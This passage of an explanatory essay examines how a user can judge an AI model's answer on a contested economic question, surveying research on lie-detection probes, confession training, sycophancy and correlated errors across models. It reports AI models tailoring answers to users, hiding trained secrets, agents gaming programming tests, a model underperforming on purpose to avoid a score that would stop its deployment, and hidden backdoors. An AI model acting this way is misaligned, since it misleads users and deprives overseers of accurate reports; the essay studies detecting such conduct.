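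The evidence on whether good behaviour carries over is mixed, and more of it concerns skill than honesty. Skill seems to carry over well between subjects. The strongest forecasting bots run on general language models that nobody trained specifically on the questions they answer, and the Metaculus questions range from elections to spaceflight. Skill carries over less well to new kinds of question, as the result on conditional forecasts showed. Astral Codex Ten adds that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one.

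Honesty looks less dependable. In the experiment by Bisbee and colleagues, ChatGPT gave nearly everyone the same plain answer about vaccines but hedged more with conservatives about illegal voting. Redwood Research has similarly complained that models barely try on tasks that are hard to check. Neither observation proves that the models were responding to the chance of being caught, because questions that are hard to check also tend to be vaguer and harder to answer.

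An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the question the same and changing only what the model is told about checking. The owner can try a small version by adding a sentence to the test that changes who is asking. The sentence would tell the model in half the runs that a panel will publish the correct figure next month, and in the other half that nobody will ever verify the answer. If the gap between the estimates for the opponent and the supporter is wider in the second half, the model's record on checkable questions deserves little weight here. If it isn't, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may not have treated the sentence as true.

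### Cognitive islands

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if one needs expertise in it to recognise an expert. Outsiders have no test of their own for expertise in such a field, and it has no links to another field where they have one. Chess is not an island, because a beginner can see who won. Moral and artistic judgement are more plausible examples.

The second condition is the one the owner can use. Outsiders cannot directly test who is right about the jobs lost in California, but they can test answers to related questions. Estimating the loss takes statistical skill, knowledge of how restaurants hire and good judgement about comparison regions, and outsiders can see the first two in ordinary forecasts.

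A statistician could test even the judgement about comparison regions by planting an effect. They would take employment figures from states that passed no wage law, secretly lower one state's fast-food job numbers by 2 percent after a certain date, and ask the model to estimate the effect of a supposed law. The correct answer would be a loss of about 2 percent. Repeating this with 33 different states and periods, and with effects of different sizes including zero, would give a record on nearly the same task the owner cares about. Half of the requests could come from an opponent of the law and half from a supporter.

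States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that no planted effect can reproduce. A capable model might also recognise the altered figures. But the test links questions with known answers to questions without them at the point where economists disagree.

Without a link of this kind, people have to choose experts using the beliefs they already hold, which Nguyen warns can lead to a runaway echo chamber. An owner who expects heavy job losses picks the model whose answers on wages seem soundest, learns from it, and becomes surer of the beliefs that led to the choice. The organiser could end up in another echo chamber with a different model, but both would at least have to accept the same answer key for the planted effects.

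## Sixth check: evidence from inside the model

A model can be good at estimating the effects of wage laws and still give the restaurant owner a different estimate from the one it computed. Suppose its internal estimate is a loss of 0.3 percent of California's fast-food jobs, but it writes 3 percent in its answer. Anyone who could read the internal estimate directly would see that the answer was tailored, without knowing any labour economics.

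Christiano and colleagues called the problem of getting at that first number "eliciting latent knowledge". Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, discusses a proposal that compares two worlds in the guarded diamond example. The diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, but a hacked camera makes the pictures identical. A reporter that simulates a human viewer must give the same answer in both worlds, while one that translates the AI's own conclusions can give different answers. So researchers are looking for an internal signal that changes with the facts even when everything a person can see stays the same.

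This check requires access to the model's internals, so the owner can't do it with a commercial chatbot. Developers have that access for their own models, and anyone can have it for open-weight ones.

### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that many of these experiments use, the list has 8,192 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict truth or falsehood from such a list.

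To train one, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". They run each statement through the model and save the activations from one layer, often at the last token. Then they fit a weight to each of the 8,192 numbers, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. A standard formula turns the sum into a probability:

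probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

If there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, a statement whose activations are 1.5 and 1.0 has a weighted sum of 2.0 and a probability of 88 percent. A statement whose activations are 0.2 and 1.4 has a weighted sum of −1.0 and a probability of 27 percent.

The researchers next test the probe on statements it was not trained on, preferably about other subjects. They may also set an alarm threshold that only 1 percent of ordinary answers would trigger. To check the owner's answer, they would run the conversation through the model and read the probe's score. A low score means the activations resemble those for false statements in the training set, but it does not show that the model lied.

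### Searching without labels

Labels limit a probe to what people already know, and mistakes in the labels can train the probe to match the labellers' judgments instead of the truth. Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear question.

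They write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and adjust the activations to remove the average difference between the two groups. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training looks for weights that make this loss as small as possible across many questions:

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that always outputs 50 percent. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The final score is usually the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, as *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) explains.

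Other things besides truth also reverse when "Yes" becomes "No". An economist who believes the law eliminated many jobs will reject the statement that it didn't, so a probe that tracks the economist's opinion can achieve as small a loss as one that tracks the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that the method does not optimise for knowledge, and used controlled experiments to show that it can find other features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the adjustment removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge either.

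Probes trained with labels did better in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which used models that answered truthfully when a prompt mentioned Alice and unreliably when it mentioned Bob. The paper scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Bob's questions harder than any in the probe's training set, the best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the knowledge available in Alice's prompts. This was encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately made the models unreliable.

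### When a model agrees with a false belief

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for such a signal in the owner's situation, where a model agrees with a mistaken user. In twelve open-weight models, Pandey identified the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that responded most differently to true and false statements. Typically, about two thirds of these heads were also among those that responded most differently to users' right and wrong beliefs.

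Switching off the shared heads in a small Gemma model raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed. The heads therefore seem to help keep the model from agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. But on contested opinions, which have no factual answer, many of the same heads produced a signal almost unrelated to the one for factual errors. It isn't clear which of the two signals a question about the minimum wage would produce.

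Probes trained on ordinary facts can fail to detect this kind of agreement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's subjects, but scored only about 0.55 on the switched answers. A probe trained on every kind of example, including switched answers, did well on all of them. So the information was in the model, but to find it the researchers needed examples of tailored answers that they had already identified.

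The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pandey took readings at the end of the prompt, when the model had just processed the user's claim, while Ying and colleagues took theirs from the model's answer. A model might represent a claim as wrong when it reads it but no longer do so when it repeats it.

The model's internal estimate may even have changed. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models give users' assertions too much weight as evidence. The models they studied also revised their answers in response to outside sources, and deferred to users even when no approval was at stake. If the owner writes that every restaurant in town has cut staff, the model's internal estimate may rise along with the number in its answer. In that case, even a perfect lie detector would find no lie, because the model would represent its wrong answer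 as true.

### Tests on models that lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the broadest recent test. The researchers first had 31 open-weight models answer trivia questions under instructions that led them to lie or be honest. Lie detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something. One type believed the user was a woman and used feminine French grammar when translating the user's sentences, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

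The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations when the model answers that question | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | The model's leaning towards yes or no on 50 other questions | 85% | 50% |

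An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 82 percent. It had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

They also found an error in an influential earlier result, that a probe caught at least 96 percent of lies with a 1 percent false alarm rate. After they corrected the code that set the alarm threshold, the figure fell to 73.2 percent.

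Suppose a detector with 65 percent balanced accuracy raises false alarms on 1 percent of honest answers, which means it catches 31 percent of lies. If the owner thinks an answer is equally likely to be honest or a lie, an alarm should raise the probability of a lie to 97 percent, but if there is no alarm, it should fall only to 41 percent. Such a detector could help a developer who examines thousands of answers, but it can do little to reassure an owner who has only one answer to judge.

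All such tests have a circularity problem. A false answer counts as a lie only if the model believes something else, and you already need a kind of lie detector to show that it does. A model trained to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may just have learned to say it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

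*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural case, Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Two Qwen models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally told the truth, so they had the knowledge. The best and simplest way to detect false answers was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated facts did about as well as this method for one of the two models and worse for the other.

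The owner can easily try this by pasting the answer into a new session and asking the model to assess "another model's" work. Asking the model to admit its errors in the original session may be less useful, because one of the Qwen models admitted to inaccuracy more often after true answers than after false ones.

### What the probes had learned

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated why probes that look accurate can fail on new material. They had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the true answers from the characters' false ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94.

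But a probe could do this just by detecting the instruction to play a character. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The scores of two of the other probes hardly changed.

Another test showed that many of the probes were tracking whether an answer followed instructions. In one example, the instruction was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The test compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. This is a serious flaw for the owner's purposes, because a tailored answer also gives users what they seem to have asked for.

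von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that included cases where the model had to follow an instruction to answer incorrectly. It scored 0.98 on the characters' answers, even when the instructions were the same. But an older probe that passed all three of their tests for misleading signals on another model, Gemma 4, still scored only 0.17 on that model's characters, so there are probably other misleading signals that nobody has identified. The researchers also used only questions that the models normally answered correctly.

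### Rewarding models for confessing

Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a confession after its main answer. The confession listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed them and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the main answer.

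In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it did not admit must be higher. For example, if it had broken its instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to admit 8.8 percent of its violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty might earn a model more reward even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so it cheats. The model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can confirm it. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than a denial that works half the time. In one experiment,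 a model learned to fool a weak grader by writing false word counts after its sentences, but its confessions became more accurate as training continued.

The argument depends on the grader being able to verify the admission. A grader can count words, but cannot easily confirm that a model raised its estimate of job losses to please the owner. Confessions failed mostly when the model did not realise it had done anything wrong. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers without giving its reason, which was to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment. In the minimum-wage case, the owner most needs to know the model's reason.

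In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used much simpler training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it secret objectives, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when others were far cheaper. The original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and made false confessions at most 1 percent of the time. But the objectives were written in the model's instructions, along with orders to keep them secret. A model that tailors an answer has no such written instruction to do so, so it may have nothing similar to report.

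Training a model to confess could make its ordinary work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by keeping the honest reporting in a separate set of weights, which are off while the main model answers.

Models without such training often recognise misconduct that they don't report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks. In 97 percent of them, the agent recognised in its reasoning that passing the test conflicted with the specification, but how often agents told the user varied widely by model. Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that reported having a specific, sinister-sounding goal, although nobody had given it one.

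### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers can validate a probe only on statements whose truth they know. A perfect score on 1,000 such statements about economics would not show whether the probe tracks the truth or what most economists would say, and the two could differ on the minimum wage. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes that work well on new datasets may still be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

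A better test would use questions that most experts once got wrong. Researchers could train a model only on text written before the error was corrected, then see whether a probe's results ever matched the evidence rather than the experts' view. But if the results always matched the experts' view, the model might simply have represented that view as true.

The model may also have no settled belief about California. It might work out an estimate only when asked, and reach a different one if the wording changes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) says that a valid probe should not label statements that are neither true nor false, but an ordinary probe gives every statement a score. A score of 50 percent could mean that the model finds the evidence balanced, that it has no view, or that the probe doesn't work on this subject. The statement being tested should at least be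 precise, for example "The law eliminated more than 1 percent of fast-food jobs".

A probe might be more useful for comparing sessions than for deciding what is true. Researchers could apply it to that statement in the sessions with an opponent and a supporter of the wage rise. If the model's answers differed but the probe's scores stayed the same, this would suggest that the model was tailoring its answers to the user. If both changed, the model's estimate might have changed, or the probe might be responding to the user's opinion. Even if the scores stayed the same, the estimate could still be wrong, for example because it was based on a mistaken study.

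### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, wants to build a system whose beliefs people can ask about directly. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. It starts by rewriting the training text to attribute each claim to a source. "The law eliminated 18,000 jobs" might become "Clemens and colleagues estimated that the law eliminated 18,000 jobs", which is true whether or not their estimate is right. The system has to infer from all the evidence how likely the claim itself is to be true. If a false claim were repeated thousands of times in the text, the system would then learn mainly about the people who make it.

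The system has a generator, which produces hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which gives the probability that a claim is true. Developers would never train the estimator on the consequences of its predictions, including whether anybody liked them, so training would not push it toward answers that please the owner. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the estimator would average their predictions. The owner and the organiser might both get the same answer, such as a 40 percent chance that the law eliminated more than 1 percent of fast-food jobs.

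In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio said that mathematical work had made him more optimistic about the approach, though he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale version would cost billions. Wiblin reports that critics worry the design might be less sound in practice than in theory and might arrive too late to matter.

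The doubt about soundness matters more for the minimum wage. Users would question the system in a "fact mode", which its training text reserves for known information. The estimator would have to extend what it learned from established facts to unsettled claims, and it might learn that a "fact" is whatever reliable sources agree on. Probes face the same difficulty. Removing the incentive to please would still be an improvement, but the estimator would have to judge the law from the same employment figures that economists already interpret differently.

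## Deciding how far to rely on the answer

Suppose the model has told the restaurant owner that a rise in their state's minimum wage would eliminate less than 1 percent of fast-food jobs. The owner takes this as a sign that restaurants can absorb the higher wage, and is thinking of opening a second restaurant. Several checks support the answer, but none is conclusive. The owner has to combine them into a single probability that the answer is true, then decide whether it is high enough to act on.

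### Combining the checks

As with Goldman's agreeing experts, each check's result multiplies the odds that the answer is true. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that result is if the answer is true than if it is false.

The owner starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. She multiplies the odds by 1.5 because the model gave the same estimate to an opponent and a supporter of the rise, by another 1.5 because the figures and the argument held up, and by 2 because a second model looked for flaws and found none. These multipliers are only illustrative. If the checks are independent, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent.

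But one mistake could produce all three results. Suppose many economists use a method that understates job losses, and both models learned it from their papers. The first model would give everyone the same wrong estimate and quote real studies correctly, and the second would find no flaw. In the extreme case, whenever the second model finds no flaw, the other two checks always come out well too, whether or not the answer is true, so they add no evidence. The three results together then count as a single ratio of 2, and the probability is about 67 percent.

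To spot this kind of overlap, the owner can imagine the most likely way the answer could be wrong and ask what result each check would have given in that case.

### Adding the stakes

Say the second restaurant will gain $50,000 if the answer is true and lose $150,000 if it is false. Opening it is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the answer is true exceeds this threshold:

threshold = loss / (loss + gain) = 150,000 / 200,000 = 75 percent

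| How the checks relate | Probability that the answer is true | Average result of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | $13,600 gain |
| One shared source of error | 67% | $16,700 loss |

The same three results therefore justify opening the restaurant only if they are independent. A threshold of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, so the checks must together supply a factor of at least 3. The second model's verdict supplies a factor of 2, so the other two checks must together supply at least 1.5.

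The union organiser may only be deciding whether to use the figure in a speech. If being wrong would hurt the organiser about as much as being right would help, any probability above 50 percent that the figure is true would justify using it. The two of them could agree completely about the evidence and still be right to act differently.

### How independent AI models are

The obvious way to get more evidence is to ask more models, but they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better, using pairs with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

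effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

If one model's agreement is worth a ratio of 2, three independent models would take the owner from 50 to 89 percent. With 1.4 models' worth of evidence, the owner would reach about 73 percent, just short of the threshold. (This is a rough guide, since the formula describes how errors average out and not how odds multiply.)

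Agreement between AI models doesn't show that an answer is true, even when the models are more accurate. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but it was often outvoted.

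*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found the highest figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone pushes everyone's error in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

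Agreement between models is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Liu had four models from different companies solve problems separately. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the answer most of them gave was right 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for the most common answer from repeated attempts by one model. Wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ, and the four models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem. They did so on 3 percent of graduate-level science questions and 14.3 percent of questions in a broad multiple-choice test.

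A yes-or-no question such as "Did the law eliminate more than 1 percent of jobs?" has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong will agree. The owner should ask each model for a number instead. Three estimates close to 0.4 percent would be better evidence than three answers of "no", although the estimates could still be close because the models used the same method.

### Between belief and rejection

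An owner who isn't sure enough to act on the answer can still use it as a list of things to look into. It might include the claim that actual wages rose much less than the legal minimum in California, or that restaurants can cut hours instead of jobs. The owner can investigate these points without accepting the conclusion. The list may leave something out, so the owner should also ask for the considerations that count most against the conclusion.

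Another option is to find a model that is likely to make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such models using file compression. If compressing two models' writing together saves little more space than compressing each separately, the two have few patterns in common. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The overall relationship between similarity and shared errors was modest, but it could help a consumer organisation recommend pairs of models.

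More independent models can be less accurate, however. Hossain and colleagues found that small open-weight models shared few errors with the leading ones but were wrong far more often. The majority answer from a panel of eleven models of both types was correct 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies. An economist who works directly from the employment data might be a better independent check than a weak model.

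The owner can also make the decision easier to reverse. Suppose a short lease reduces the possible loss from $150,000 to $50,000 and the possible gain from $50,000 to $40,000. The threshold falls to 50 / (50 + 40), or 56 percent, so opening is worthwhile even if the checks share a source of error. The short lease is better than the long one until the owner is about 91 percent sure of the answer.

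### Creating the missing facts

A state government has an option that the owner lacks, which is to run a pilot. It could raise the minimum wage in 20 randomly chosen counties this year and in another 20 two years later. As in a randomised medical trial, the counties still waiting would serve as the comparison group, so nobody would have to argue about which regions to use. (The owner could raise pay in one restaurant, but that would not show the effect of a law that raises competitors' costs too.)

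Chance differences between counties would still blur the result. If fast-food employment growth varies between counties by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the margin of error is:

1.96 × 4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

This pilot could detect a loss of 5 percent, but it could not distinguish Dube's estimate of 0.3 percent from the alternative of 1.3 percent. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 490 counties in each group, and Texas, the state with the most counties, has only 254. Adjusting for each county's earlier growth would lower the number needed, to about 123 per group if it halved the unexplained variation.

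Some errors would remain in a pilot of any size. If a company moves ten jobs across a county line to avoid the rise, the state has lost no jobs, but the comparison shows a loss of ten on one side and a gain of ten on the other. Employers in the later counties might also cut jobs in anticipation of the rise, which would hide part of the effect. Two years may be too short to see whether restaurants replace workers with machines.

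The pilot would also measure only this rise, in this state, in these years. It could not show how many jobs California lost, or whether higher pay justifies a given loss of jobs. But the owner and the organiser could both watch what it measured, instead of arguing about a past that nobody can observe. The state should publish its measure of employment and its method of analysis beforehand, so that neither side can choose them after seeing the results.

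### The case for deferring to AI advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, expects AI advice to eventually settle many questions that people now leave to partisan judgement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman described AI advisers that officials could cite when making unpopular decisions, once the advisers had proved themselves on forecasts anyone can score. Shulman's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when a trusted adviser could have told governments that spending far more on early vaccines was worth the risk of embarrassment if a vaccine failed.

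People could compare models built by rival groups instead of trusting one company's model. Shulman suggests that computer scientists on the left and the right could each train a model to predict events accurately, then look inside it for what it represents as true. If the approach works, the models' answers should converge, much as scientists of different religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived. A voter who doesn't understand the technology could still see that political opponents had reached the same answer. The owner and the organiser might each consult a model built by their own side and get the same estimate of job losses.

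A party that doesn't trust a stronger model could cross-examine it with a weaker model of its own. The stronger model would have to follow rules such as stating its hypotheses in advance and keeping its answers consistent. Developers could test the rules by training a model to lie and seeing whether it can lie without breaking them. Shulman wants the rules to be few and simple, so that nobody can write them to favour a particular conclusion.

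Having a rival company's model check an answer matters most when the original model's maker has a stake in it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. The bias showed up only in statistical tests across many answers, so one user would be unlikely to notice it.

An adviser only has to be better than the alternative to be worth deferring to. The owner would otherwise listen to a restaurant association and the organiser to a union, and both have an interest in the answer. Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared ratings of 100 posts on X. The fact-checking bots Grok and Perplexity agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 and 57.7 percent of the time, respectively, while the human fact-checkers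 agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. The agreement rates for versions of Grok accessed directly, outside X, did not differ significantly from the human rate.

There are early signs of the convergence Shulman expects. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch found that all the most widely used chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards views closer to those of experts. But moderate answers need not be true, and experts are divided on the minimum wage. Grok and Perplexity, the bots studied by Renault and colleagues, gave the same rating to only 52.6 percent of the posts they both checked, and on 13.6 percent one rated the post true and the other false. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats to ask Perplexity.

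Shulman acknowledges several limits. A model has few independent recessions or pandemics to learn from, because there has been only one history. A developer could hide a backdoor that changes a model's behaviour when it receives a secret signal, and current methods cannot reliably find one. Most voters couldn't examine a model themselves, and some people would rather have an adviser that protects their beliefs. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

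### The case against

Agreement between models is convincing only if they could easily have disagreed. Scientists of different religions agreed on when the dinosaurs lived despite strong reasons to differ. Left-wing and right-wing developers might both start from the same economics papers, so agreement between their models would be less convincing. *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that when Grok and the second model in its comparison err in the same direction, their agreement overstates their accuracy.

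Human advisers are biased too, but their mistakes are probably more varied. If three people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, which is within Spiro's range for human forecasters, they are worth 2.1 independent advisers, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models. One model may still be better than one person. But if everybody replaces many mediocre human advisers with the same few excellent models, they all risk making the same mistakes.

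People might also lose the ability to notice errors. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that reliance on AI could erode people's own skills and that expert review of AI work could lapse. An economist who has spent ten years approving a model's wage studies may no longer be able to do one unaided. Several of the owner's checks depend on a statistician or an economist who can still recognise a bad analysis, so those checks would then weaken without any visible change.

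Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries about AI systems that seem competent to most people but are not. Dai distinguishes AI that doesn't try to solve a problem from AI that tries but isn't good enough. Users often notice the lack of effort, even on easy tasks. If developers fix that, the remaining errors will be honest mistakes in work that looks right to both people and the AI. Dai was discussing AI safety research, but the worry applies equally to wage laws. Asking a sincerely mistaken model to confess, or checking whether it changes its answer for different readers, won't reveal the mistake. Removing dishonesty could therefore make people more confident without making the hardest answers any more accurate.

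### Evidence that should move each side

Supporters of Shulman's forecast of convergence should accept either of two outcomes as evidence against it. Models that rival parties train for accuracy might keep disagreeing along party lines. Or the models might agree but turn out to be wrong on questions whose answers emerge later, which would be worse because their agreement would have misled people.

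The most relevant evidence for critics who fear deception would come from deliberate attempts to deceive. *What's important in AI for epistemics* proposes having a team make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, then checking whether the people it advises notice or make terrible forecasts. If people regularly catch the bad advice, critics should worry less. If they don't, supporters should accept that a good experience with an adviser is weak evidence of its honesty. Repeating the test with people who have relied on AI for years would show whether their skills had faded.

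That test would not answer Dai, because an honestly mistaken adviser isn't trying to mislead anyone. Shulman suggests a test that comes closer. It gives a model only the information available in 1900 and checks whether the model anticipates quantum mechanics. Success on many such cases would show that a model can reach truths the experts of the time had missed. As with forecasting tests on past events, the difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training data.

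Before the state begins its minimum-wage pilot, the owner and the organiser could each choose a model and publish its forecast. *What's important in AI for epistemics* suggests that people commit more readily to a method before they know whether it will contradict them. If both models forecast a loss below 1 percent and the pilot finds 5 percent, the critics will have a clear example of a shared error. If both are right, the result will favour deference only slightly, because a useful record needs dozens of questions and the pilot settles only one.
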